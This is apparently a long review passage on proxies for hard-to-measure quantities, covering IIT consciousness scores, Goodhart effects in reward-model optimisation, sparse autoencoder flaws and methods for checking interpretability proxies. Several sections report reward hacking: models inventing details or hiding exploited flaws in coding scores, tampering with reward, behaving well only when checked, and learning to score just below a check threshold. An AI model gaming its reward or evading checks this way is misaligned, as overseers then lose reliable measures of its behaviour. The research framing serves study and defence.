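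In 2016, Silvia Casarotto and colleagues tested the index on 150 people whose state of consciousness was known, mostly from what they reported at the time or after waking. A single cutoff separated the conscious from the unconscious cases without error, although the researchers had chosen it using these same people. They then applied it to patients with brain injuries. Of the 38 patients whom doctors had classed as minimally conscious from their behaviour, 36 scored in the conscious range, as did 9 of the 43 who seemed entirely unresponsive. Some of those nine may have been conscious without being able to show it, but there was no independent way to check.

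None of this depends on Φ. The index is a correlate of consciousness that researchers calibrated against people's reports, so it would remain useful to doctors even if IIT turned out to be false. For the same reason, its success is only weak evidence for the theory. Barrett and colleagues note that the results fit a more modest version of IIT that leaves out its formula, and arguably also rival theories such as global workspace theory, which links consciousness to information that becomes available throughout the brain.

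The calibration also limits the index's use, because the cutoff applies only to human brains measured with a particular pulse and set of electrodes. Finding a cutoff for a computer chip would require chips already known to be conscious or unconscious.

### A ring with a proven Φ

Until recently, nobody had proved how fast Φ can grow in any family of systems that meets all the theory's requirements. Mayeux (2026), in *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates*, does so for a very simple one, with a proof checked in the Lean proof assistant. The units form a ring. At each step, a unit turns on if an odd number of three units are on: itself and its next two neighbours clockwise. For every ring of at least eight units whose number N is not a multiple of three, the whole ring has a higher φₛ than any part of it, so the theory counts it as a single conscious system.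 When all the units are on,

Φ ≥ 2^⌊N²/8⌋ × 2^(−N)/(2N) − 1

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For 20 units, this is about 26.8 million, and for 40 units it is about 1.8 × 10^46.

Nearly all of this comes from relations. Every run of at least three consecutive units is a distinction. In a ring of 20, at least 81 of these runs pass through any given unit. Every group of two or more of them forms a relation, which makes about 2.4 × 10^24 relations. Mayeux uses deliberately crude estimates, so the true Φ is probably far higher than the bound.

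However, the bound is negative for systems of up to 11 units, so it gives no information about them. Exact calculations are feasible only up to about a dozen units, so systems whose Φ grows at very different rates can look much the same at every size anyone can compute. A proxy that tracks Φ well in networks of six units, as in Nilsen and colleagues' test, could fail badly in networks of 20.

The ring also shows that trying fewer cuts, which can only overestimate Φ in IIT 3.0, can underestimate φₛ under the new definition in IIT 4.0. IIT 4.0 chooses the cut with the smallest loss per possible connection severed, then reports that cut's total loss. In a ring of eight units, the cuts that disrupt only one unit lose 1 bit and sever 7 possible connections, or 1/7 of a bit per connection. One cut into three parts disrupts up to four units but severs at least 36 possible connections, so it loses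 at most 1/9 of a bit per connection. Mayeux proves that φₛ is at least 4, but a search limited to cuts that disrupt one unit would return 1.

It is hard to believe that a ring of 20 simple units is highly conscious. In 2014, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson made a similar objection about large grids of inactive logic gates, whose Φ also has no upper limit. Barrett and colleagues reply that a high Φ does not have to mean a rich experience. An inactive grid never changes, and according to the theory it would experience only empty space. The ring doesn't change either when all its units are on, so that part of the reply applies to it too. But Albantakis and colleagues equate Φ with the quantity of consciousness, so accepting the reply means giving up part of the theory as they state it.

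The proof is also about a mathematical model, not a device that runs it. A real circuit has parts within its parts, and the theory would require comparing all the ways of dividing it up.

### Scores for language models

IIT assigns consciousness to physical things. A language model is a set of calculations, which can run on a graphics chip or an ordinary processor. The activations would be practically the same on both, but the physical parts and their effects on one another would differ, so Φ could differ too. A score calculated from activations cannot reflect this difference, because it measures the calculations rather than the hardware. Supporters of IIT generally expect the hardware to have low Φ, since they think current computers lack the necessary causal structure.

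Calculating Φ for the hardware is infeasible. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 billion transistors. If each one counts as a unit, the number of ways to divide them into two groups has about 24 billion digits.

Langer and colleagues calculated Φ for an artificial agent's internal model of its surroundings. The agent learns to move along a racetrack without touching the walls. Its model has a few discrete variables and no memory beyond the present state, so Φ is well defined. As the model's predictions improved, some of the integrated information measures rose, in some cases only weakly. These measurements describe the structure of what the agent learned, and the computer running the simulation could have a completely different Φ.

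Akbari, Sameti and colleagues (2026), in *Toward IIT-Inspired Consciousness in LLMs*, trained a language model to increase a score based on integrated information theory. They compressed the vector for each token in the model's answer to a few numbers, then marked each number as 1 if it was above average and 0 if not. They treated these ones and zeros as the theory's "units", counted how often each pattern of them followed another from one token to the next, and used the frequencies as transition probabilities.

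Besides choosing a different object, Akbari and colleagues only observe the states that occur in the text, whereas the theory's procedure involves setting the system to every possible state. Five units have 1,024 possible transitions, and they have to estimate the frequencies of all of them from the answers to a single prompt. The next token also depends on all the earlier tokens, not only the latest one, so the "system" has the kind of memory for which Barrett and colleagues say Φ is undefined.

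Akbari and colleagues could calculate Φ only for systems of up to three units. Their main experiments therefore use "intrinsic information", which measures how strongly each state determines the states before and after it. This score involves no cuts, so it does not measure integration. Suppose each of four units switches between on and off at every step. Each state fully determines the next, and its intrinsic information is 4 bits in each direction, the highest possible for four units. But the units have no effect on one another, so the integrated information is 0.

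The researchers added this score to a reward for correct answers. On a set of difficult science questions, one version of the model's answers were 31% shorter than the original model's. Its accuracy was 23%, compared with 17% for the original model and 40% for a model trained only on the reward for correct answers. On mathematics problems, accuracy stayed at 89% while the answers became up to 27% shorter.

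Akbari and colleagues suggest that the answers became shorter because the model became more conscious of its current state, although they say that a high score does not show that a model is conscious. A simpler explanation is that the score rewards predictable sequences. The trained model's word choice did become more predictable, and a model can achieve that by leaving out repetition and digressions, without any change in how integrated its parts are.

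## What happens when a proxy is optimised

Akbari and colleagues' training on intrinsic information is a likely example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The law can apply even to a proxy whose errors average zero, because optimisation favours items whose value the proxy overestimates.

### Choosing the highest score

Suppose a researcher scores 100 items with a proxy that equals the ideal quantity plus an independent error, where the quantity and the error each have a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The proxy's correlation with the ideal quantity is then 0.71. On average, the item with the highest proxy score scores about 3.55 but has a true value of about 1.77, while the item with the highest true value averages 2.51.

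A high score can come from a high true value or a lucky error. Here the two vary equally, so each accounts for half of the winning score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. For normal distributions with a mean of zero, an item with score s has an expected true value of

s × Var(ideal) / (Var(ideal) + Var(error))

Anyone who knows both variances can use this to correct the winner's score, but the correction doesn't change the ranking. The highest-scoring of 10,000 items scores 5.45 and has an average true value of 2.72. The gap between score and true value is wider than with 100 items, but in this case selecting from more items still yields a better one.

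Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that selecting for high proxy scores can lose its entire benefit if the proxy's error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are far more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose each score is the sum of a standard normal true value and an independent error, and the chance that the error exceeds x is 1/x³ for any x above 1. Items that score at least 3 have an average true value of about 1.3. The average falls to 0.31 for items that score at least 10 and to 0.03 for those that score at least 100, compared with 0 for a random item. An error exceeds 10 once in a thousand items, while a true value does so about once in 10^23, so nearly all very high scores are due to large errors.

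Selection can also do harm when the errors depend on the item. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers to a prompt. Two common answers, each with probability 0.49, have true acceptabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. A rare answer, with probability 0.02, has an acceptability of 0.4, but a spurious feature gives it the highest reward. Over all answers, reward and acceptability are still positively correlated. Answers drawn at random have an average acceptability of 0.74. Taking the highest-reward answer out of four raises this to 0.84, because the four seldom include the rare answer. Taking the best of 100 lowers it to 0.47, because the 100 include the rare answer 87% of the time.

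### Selection, training and gaming

Choosing among existing results can exploit only the errors in those results. Training directly on a proxy optimises it more strongly, because training changes the system to raise the score and can exploit errors that no sample would contain. For example, Sutter and colleagues' alignment maps reached perfect interchange intervention accuracy on untrained networks because they were trained to maximise it.

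Training can also do damage when the proxy contains no measurement error. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* describes a world whose value is x + y, where x is happiness and y is beauty. Limited resources keep 2^x + 2^y to at most 20. If only happiness is measurable, the proxy is x. Starting from x = 3 and y = 3, maximising the proxy pushes beauty down to its minimum of 0 and happiness up to 4.25, so the total falls from 6 to 4.25. Starting from x = 2 and y = 2, maximising the proxy would raise the total slightly, from 4 to 4.25.

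Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved in 2020 that if every feature uses up limited resources, maximising a proxy eventually drives all the features it leaves out to their lowest possible values. Neth adds that the result is worse than doing nothing if at least one omitted feature matters so much that any world with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. The theorem only describes the end point of optimisation, so it can't be used to work out how much optimisation is safe.

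An agent that knows about its score can also interfere with the measurement, for example by tampering with its reward signal or by behaving well only when it expects a check. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that their results might not hold for more capable ones. Neth cites later evidence that language models exploit flaws in the scoring of coding tasks and hide this. A proxy's past accuracy is then a poor guide to its future accuracy, because the agent can create errors that were not there when researchers tested the proxy.

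### Overoptimising a reward model

The best-measured case is the reward model, a network trained on people's comparisons of answers to predict which answer they would prefer. Developers then tune a language model to get high scores from it. Measuring the effect on real human preferences is expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced people with a six-billion-parameter "gold" reward model. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels for 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimised against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

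The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model, the gold score was close to

d(α − βd) for best-of-n

d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β are constants fitted separately for each method. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

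Larger proxies and proxies trained on more comparisons gave better gold scores. Independent, normally distributed errors in the proxy cannot explain the fall in gold scores under optimisation, so Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding extra length after it stops helping.

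*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. However, a quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the general shape.

The gold score does not always fall as the proxy is optimised, at least over the range that researchers test. *APLOT* (2025) describes a more robust reward model whose choices kept improving in gold score as n grew. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen and Llama models with a KL penalty and found that the gold score levelled off instead of falling. They used one proxy reward model from each family, and the two were equally accurate on held-out comparisons (79.8%). The table shows how much of the gain in proxy score had no matching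 gain in gold score, and how the models answered simple factual questions and questions about things that don't exist.

| Language model | Proxy | Gain without gold support | Factual questions left unanswered | Invented details about nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None (before training) | – | 10% | 83% |
| Llama | None (before training) | – | 21% | 95% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 41% | 10% | 97% |
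| Llama | Qwen | 61% | 10% | 100% |
| Qwen | Llama | 43% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | Llama | 66% | 98% | 30% |

Neither proxy could check facts. The Qwen proxy gave higher scores to confident details, so models trained on it invented such details. The Llama proxy gave higher scores to responses that seemed diligent, so models trained on it explained how to look up the answer instead of giving it. Tracking only invented details would have made the Llama proxy appear to improve honesty. The two proxies were equally accurate, so their accuracy could not have predicted that optimising them would have such different results.

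Optimisation did not worsen every error that the proxies missed. Both proxies gave about the same score whether or not an answer agreed with a user's mistaken suggestion, but such agreement did not become more common. Wang and colleagues conclude that optimisation increases what a proxy rewards, but does not affect how often models make errors that the proxy merely fails to penalise.

It is less clear whether more capable models overoptimise more. Gao and colleagues compared two sizes of language model and found almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores in both. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) instead cites a 2022 study by Pan and colleagues in which the gap grew with the optimiser's capability.

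### How far the preference data can take a model

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. They treat the quality of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If K is the allowed KL divergence, M the number of comparisons and p the share of answers relevant to a given prompt, the gain in true quality is at most roughly

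σ√(2 × min(K, log(pM)))

Once K exceeds log(pM), further optimisation has no more information to use. The best-of-n divergence is about log n − 1, so n should grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. Returns diminish quickly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%.

They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters. For their smallest proxy, the best gold score grew in proportion to √(log M), with an R² of 0.992. Log M fitted almost equally well (0.990), and √M fitted much worse (0.803). This is strong evidence that growth is slow but weaker evidence for the square root, although tests on two larger proxies favoured it.

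### Sparse autoencoders

Interpretability researchers also optimise proxies, most directly when they train sparse autoencoders. They want each of an autoencoder's features to match a real concept, but they cannot train for that directly, so they train the autoencoder to reconstruct the network's activations accurately with few active features.

Even the number of active features is hard to optimise. It changes only when a feature switches on or off, so it has no useful gradient. Researchers therefore often penalise the L1 norm, the sum of the features' sizes, instead. *Research report alternative sparsity methods* points out that this substitute has been proven to find sparse solutions only in much simpler problems.

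The L1 penalty causes a systematic error called shrinkage. For a single feature with true activation g, training looks for the value h that minimises

(g − h)² + λh

where λ is the strength of the penalty. The solution is h = g − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.2, an activation of 1 becomes 0.9, one of 0.15 becomes 0.05, and one of 0.05 disappears. *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* derives the same kind of constant loss and confirms the problem in a small language model. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reduces it by applying the penalty only to the part of the autoencoder that decides whether a feature is active, and not to the part that estimates its size. TopK autoencoders avoid the penalty by keeping only the k largest activations.

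*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a deeper problem that these fixes don't solve, called feature absorption. The word "short" always starts with S, so an ideal autoencoder would activate both a "starts with S" feature and a "short" feature for it. If the two directions are perpendicular and each feature has an activation of 1, the L1 penalty is proportional to 2. A single feature that points halfway between them reconstructs the same vector with an activation of only 1.41. It also reduces the number of active features from two to one, so training would favour absorption even if researchers could optimise that number directly.

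Chanin and colleagues found this exact case in an autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B. One feature responded to most words starting with S but not to "short". A separate feature encoded that word's first letter. They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested. Absorption is a serious weakness for safety monitoring because a feature that seems to detect deception could silently miss some kinds of it.

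Too much sparsity can also merge features that tend to occur together. In a toy model, *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) recovered the true features when the autoencoder had the correct average number of active features, 11, but got mixtures with 5 or 18. *Feature Hedging* (2025) shows that minimising reconstruction error causes similar mixing when the autoencoder has too few features in total, because representing several features badly can give a lower error than representing one well. Nobody knows the correct average number of active features, or the correct total, for a real language model.

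### Whether better scores make better autoencoders

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared over 200 autoencoders of seven types on eight measures, including tests of whether researchers can remove one concept without affecting others. Better reconstruction at a given sparsity did not reliably mean better results on the other measures. Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn broad and narrow features at several levels, were mediocre at reconstruction but did best on five of the eight measures at typical levels of sparsity. Larger feature dictionaries improved reconstruction but worsened absorption for nearly every type.

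ReLU autoencoders, the oldest type, had the worst reconstruction and also did worst on four of the other measures. Reconstruction could therefore identify a bad design, but it was a poor guide to choosing among the better ones. The practical tests are also imperfect proxies. Hierarchical designs were better at removing unwanted concepts, but this advantage did not appear in a smaller language model, and simpler methods beat autoencoders on several tasks.

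A proxy can also miss an improvement. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* reports that a small penalty on the autoencoder's weights roughly doubled the success rate of steering a model with its features, while the average score for automatic explanations of those features hardly changed.

### Keeping optimisation within limits

Optimising a proxy can still be useful. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, moderate optimisation raised the gold score, and stopping at the peak would have kept the gain. To stop in time, developers need an independent sign of whether true quality is still rising. Neth points out that this may be hard to get when harm is delayed or involves things nobody can measure.

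The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends held-out human judgments and adversarial prompts for this purpose. Choosing a stopping point by a held-out score is also selection, though mild. If 60 checkpoints are equally good and their held-out scores have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest score will be about 0.12 too high on average.

Wang and colleagues tried building checks into training by replacing the proxy score with the gold score for a random share of answers and adding a penalty if the proxy score had been far too high. When the expected penalty was the same, frequent small penalties worked better than rare large ones. When they instead checked only answers with suspiciously high proxy scores, slightly more answers than expected scored just below the threshold for checking, a first sign that the model was learning to avoid the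 checks.

Developers can also limit the KL divergence from the original model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, and did not improve the score at any given divergence. Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau in gold scores to their penalty.

Such a limit offers little protection against heavy-tailed errors. If the chance of an error above x is 1/x³, as in the example, the chance of an error above a million is 10^−18. Raising that chance to one in 100,000 adds at least 10 to the average proxy score but produces a divergence of only about 0.0003 nats. The model can therefore get a very high score while the quality of almost all its answers stays the same. Kwa and colleagues found no clear sign of heavy tails in two open reward models. They also prove that loosening the penalty can raise true quality without limit when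 errors are light-tailed and independent, but doubt that real errors are independent.

The divergence limits how far average true quality can fall only if, under the original model, the probability of an answer drops quickly as its quality gets worse. If true quality is normally distributed under that model with standard deviation σ, a divergence of K nats can lower the average by at most σ√(2K), which is one standard deviation at 0.5 nats and about 4.5 at 10 nats. If a few very rare answers are catastrophic, the argument about heavy tails also applies to harm, and even a tiny divergence can make the average outcome far worse.

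## Ways to check a proxy against its ideal

Anyone who reports a proxy, not just a developer who optimises one, needs independent evidence of how well it tracks the ideal quantity. Sometimes a few exact measurements are enough, as with the neurons that GUIDED-AP patches in each layer. But most ideal quantities can't be measured exactly on the system of interest, so researchers test the proxy on other systems or prove bounds on the ideal quantity.

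### Networks with planted circuits

Hitchcock and Hoogland tested samplers on deep linear networks because a formula gives the right answer there. For circuits, transformers compiled with Tracr serve the same purpose. But Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, point out that these transformers are very unlike trained ones, because most of their weights and activations are zero and no two features share the same neurons.

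Gupta and colleagues trained 86 small transformers to run known algorithms, nearly all of them Tracr programs. They assigned each part of a program to an attention head or perceptron layer. During training, they ran interchange interventions, which replace a component's activations with those from another input, and penalised any difference between the network's output and the program's. With this penalty alone, components outside the intended circuit still influenced the output, so they swapped those components' activations too and penalised any resulting change.

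Researchers can then run a circuit-finding method on these networks and see how highly it ranks the planted connections. The usual score, AUROC, is the chance that a random connection from the circuit ranks above a random one from outside it, so guessing scores 0.5 on average. A method can have a high AUROC and still make many errors, because circuits are small. Suppose 18 of 262 connections belong to the circuit and 12 irrelevant ones rank above all 18. The AUROC is 0.95, but only 6 of the top 18 connections are in the circuit.

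On 16 of the networks, Conmy and colleagues' automated method clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over the components. Earlier comparisons on circuits found by hand had not shown a clear difference between the two. Attribution patching did poorly. Gupta and colleagues noticed that gradients in the planted networks were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks until every swap succeeded. They suggest that methods that fail on such simple networks will also fail on the largest language models. The small gradients weaken that argument, since attribution patching may have failed because of how the circuits were planted.

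*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for finding circuits on a planted circuit for IOI, the task with Mary and John, and on ordinary language models. Nobody knows the correct circuit in the ordinary models, so for these the table gives the average distance between the selected circuits' behaviour and the whole model's, where 0 is best.

| Method | Planted circuit, AUROC | GPT-2, distance | Qwen-2.5, distance |
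|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Activation patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

A method's rank on planted circuits is a poor guide to its rank on a real model. Activation patching did worse than random scores on the planted circuit but best on GPT-2. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples because the method is slow, and that the method misses interactions because it changes one connection at a time. The two tests also measure different things, since a circuit can reproduce a behaviour without containing the planted connections.

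The benchmark also contains fewer independent tests than its size suggests. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) discarded 48 of the benchmark's networks because their circuits duplicated those of eight others. They trained a graph neural network on known circuits and used it to predict new ones. Its predictions had a median AUROC of 0.946 on 16 held-out cases. The training and test circuits all came from the same planting procedure, so the predictor may partly have learned to recognise traces of that procedure. Tan and colleagues limit their conclusions to planted circuits.

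Even the "known" answer is slightly uncertain. When Gupta and colleagues replaced activations with zeros, some components outside the planted circuits affected the output, but these components had no effect when their activations were swapped or replaced with averages. The planted circuits may not be entirely correct, or zeros may be an unreliable replacement, as many researchers believe.

### Controls that should fail

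Researchers can test a method for revealing what a network has learned by applying it to a network that has learned nothing, where it should find little. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues ran this test on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that affect a classifier's output. Some popular methods produced nearly the same maps after the researchers replaced the classifier's weights with random ones.

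Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, repeated the test for sparse autoencoders, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. A language model wrote an explanation of each feature and then used it to judge whether the right tokens were highlighted in a text. For the largest model, the scores were similar whether the weights were trained or random. The test can still detect a complete lack of structure. When Heap and colleagues replaced each token's vector with fresh random noise, the scores fell almost to chance.

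A high explanation score is therefore not enough to show that an autoencoder has found something the network learned. But features in a random network can still be real and easy to explain, because the network gives different words different activations and a feature may respond to a single word. Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, which revealed a difference that the explanation scores had missed. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, while in random ones most features stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

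The result of such a control depends on the choice of random network. Networks with random weights matching the mean and variance of the trained weights gave results closer to the trained model's than networks with the weights from the start of training. The gap in explanation scores between trained and random models was also larger for small models, and a 2023 study found that the scores distinguished trained one-layer transformers from random ones.

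Passing the control, by distinguishing a trained network from an untrained one, is only modest evidence for a proxy. A score that measured only the size of the weights could pass without revealing anything about what either network computes. Failing the control, as with Sutter and colleagues' alignment maps, is more informative because it shows that the score alone can't be used as evidence of learning.

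### Attacks and certificates

Some ideals are worst cases, such as the smallest margin by which a classifier prefers the right answer across all small changes to an input. An attack searches for a change that reduces the margin, and the margin it finds is an upper bound on the smallest margin. A certificate is a proof that the margin never falls below some value, which is a lower bound. If the two bounds are equal, researchers know the worst case exactly.

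Suppose the input x can be anything from −1 to 1 and the margin is

0.5 + max(0, x + 1) − max(0, x)

An attack that starts at x = 0.5 and follows the gradient stays there, because the margin is 1.5 for every x from 0 to 1. The true minimum is 0.5, at x = −1. A simple certificate bounds each term separately. The first maximum is at least 0 and the second is at most 1, so the margin is at least −0.5. Together, the attack and the certificate show only that the minimum margin is between −0.5 and 1.5.

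More work on both the attack and the certificate closes the gap between them. An attack that starts at x = −0.5 moves down to −1 and finds the margin of 0.5. Splitting the range at 0 improves the certificate. On the left half, the first maximum is at least 0 and the second is exactly 0. On the right half, the first is at least 1 and the second is at most 1. Both halves give a lower bound of 0.5.

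Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed in 2018 that many published defences had looked strong because their gradients were unhelpful to attackers. Seven of the nine recent defences they examined relied on this effect, and new attacks broke six of them completely and one partially. As with the failed adversaries against KataGo, the earlier attacks had given valid bounds that were far from the worst case.

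On small networks, the gap between attacks and certificates can nearly disappear. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* uses α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier that combines bounds with repeated splitting, to check whether a circuit's output stays close to the full network's for every small change to an image. With up to 45 seconds of splitting per query, the verifier left 1–5% of cases undecided on four image networks. Verification remains limited for state-of-the-art models, where researchers often have only the bound from an attack.

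Attacks are useful because a single success proves that a proxy can differ from its ideal. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites earlier work in which circuits that seemed faithful on ordinary examples did poorly on examples chosen to break them. A certificate covers only the changes the researcher specified. For example, a proof that no pixel change smaller than 1% can fool a classifier doesn't show whether rotating the image can.

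### Statistical certificates

When a proof is infeasible, researchers can bound an average score by sampling. Ordinary confidence intervals are valid only if researchers choose the number of samples in advance. In practice, they often watch the score and stop when it looks good, which makes a misleading result more likely. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) gives a method that remains valid even if they monitor the score constantly. Researchers specify a distribution of inputs, a distribution of interventions and a score between 0 and 1. The method then gives a lower bound on the average score at a stated confidence level.

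The method works like a series of bets. Suppose a researcher wants to show that two networks agree on at least 90% of interventions. The researcher starts with an imaginary dollar and repeatedly bets on agreement, at odds that would be fair if the true rate were exactly 90%. If the true rate is 90% or lower, the chance that the dollar ever grows to $20 is at most 5%, so the researcher can stop as soon as it does and accept the claim with 95% confidence. At the highest stake Asiaee allows, each agreement multiplies the money by 1.05 and each disagreement multiplies it by 0.55. Reaching $20 takes 62 agreements if there are no disagreements, and about 12 more for each disagreement.

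Asiaee tested this on a network that recognises handwritten digits, after reducing one of its layers from 512 neurons to 256. Each intervention swaps some of the remaining neurons' values between two images, in both the original and the reduced network. The score is the share of swaps after which the two networks predict the same digit. The table compares the betting method with a simpler one that ignores how much the scores vary.

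| How the layer was reduced | Agreement, 10% of values swapped | Samples to certify 0.90, betting | Samples to certify 0.90, simpler method | Agreement, 50% of values swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging neurons | 0.984 | 93 | 1,219 | 0.559 |
| Removing the least variable neurons | 0.990 | 64 | 1,141 | 0.689 |
| Removing neurons at random | 0.954 | 249 | 3,549 | 0.521 |

Each neuron is swapped independently, so the percentages of values swapped are averages. At 10%, all three reduced networks qualify for the certificate. At 50%, none does, and the merged network that needed only 93 samples agrees with the original just over half the time. Both results are correct because they apply to different distributions of interventions, so Asiaee recommends reporting several distributions.

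The last row also serves as a control. Removing neurons at random gets the same certificate as the more careful methods, so the certificate is weak evidence that the chosen neurons are special. The results for the IOI task in GPT-2 are similar. Certifying that restoring a circuit recovers at least 90% of the normal behaviour on average took 110 samples for a circuit of 3 heads and 102 for a circuit of 13, and the certificates cannot show which circuit is the better explanation.

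Researchers can also sample more of the interventions that seem likely to fail, provided they weight those results less so that the average still describes the original distribution. In Asiaee's tests, this did not reduce the number of samples needed. In one borderline case, sampling that adapted to earlier failures needed a median of 3,800 samples to certify 0.90, compared with 1,217 for ordinary sampling.

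An average also gives little information about rare failures. A certificate of 0.90 allows a failure in one intervention out of ten. Certifying a failure rate below one in a million with the same betting limits would take about six million samples with no failures.

### Proofs on small networks

A formal proof can cover every input in a region, including the rare ones. To prove that a circuit is faithful, *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* places a copy of the circuit beside the full network and gives both the same input. A verifier then tries to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a set amount. The search for a circuit removes one component at a time and leaves it out if the proof still succeeds. The table compares these circuits with ones checked only on the original images.

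| Network | Components | Average circuit size, images only | Share of those that pass verification | Average circuit size, proved | Time per proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway images | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |

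The circuits in the third column took less than a second each to find, but on every network more than half of them failed verification. The comparison was demanding, because the researchers had checked each circuit on only three images. The proofs are also narrow, covering only small changes to those three images. For handwritten digits, no pixel could change by more than 0.01. When the limit was 0.05, the average proved circuit grew to 29 of the network's 31 neurons, so it was hardly simpler than the network itself.

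Proofs can also give a lower bound on the size of the smallest faithful circuit. Suppose that removing neuron 3 breaks the network's behaviour, and so does removing neurons 1 and 2 together. If adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful, every faithful circuit must include neuron 3 and at least one of neurons 1 and 2, so it has at least two neurons. The researchers prove that adding components never breaks faithfulness when it is defined by certain combined guarantees about inputs and replacement values. In some of their tests on handwritten digits, the lower bound equalled the size of the circuit they had found, which proves that no smaller faithful circuit exists.

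None of this is close to working on a language model. The digit network has 10,479 weights, and its proofs took about 20 seconds per neuron. At that rate, one pass through the 36,864 perceptron neurons of the smallest GPT-2 would take more than eight days, and each proof would be far harder.

Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, certify an explanation of a network by ruling out rival explanations. Their networks take three coloured digits as input. The first digit selects one of the other two, and the network outputs whether the selected digit is at least 5. In the available images, high digits are reddish and low ones greenish, so a network could succeed by using either shape or colour. Ordinary networks trained on 60,000 such images made no errors on new images of the same kind, but their answers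 differed from the shape rule on 26% of edits to a single digit.

The procedure starts with every candidate explanation that fits the available images. It finds an edit, such as recolouring a digit, for which the candidates predict different results, tries it on the network and discards the candidates that predicted wrongly. It stops when the remaining candidates' predictions differ by at most 0.05 on every permitted edit. If the original candidates included the correct explanation, the remaining candidates' predictions are then all within 0.05 of the network's output on every permitted edit. Khanzadeh and colleagues audited 18 small networks, using an average of 13.6 edits per image. This guarantee held in all 1,728 runs where the original candidates included the correct explanation.

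That condition is also the method's main weakness. Three of the networks had a hidden second route for the first digit, which no candidate explanation included. When the researchers could also set the internal unit that was supposed to represent this digit, and allowed larger edits, 97% of runs on these networks ended with an invalid certificate. All the candidates gave the same wrong account of what that unit did, so the procedure had no basis for testing it.

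Khanzadeh and colleagues therefore recommend trying random interventions afterwards, including ones on which the candidates agree. Twenty of these exposed 69% of the invalid certificates. The number needed depends on how often the explanation is wrong. If it fails on 5% of interventions, 20 random ones have a 64% chance of revealing the problem, and 60 have a 95% chance.
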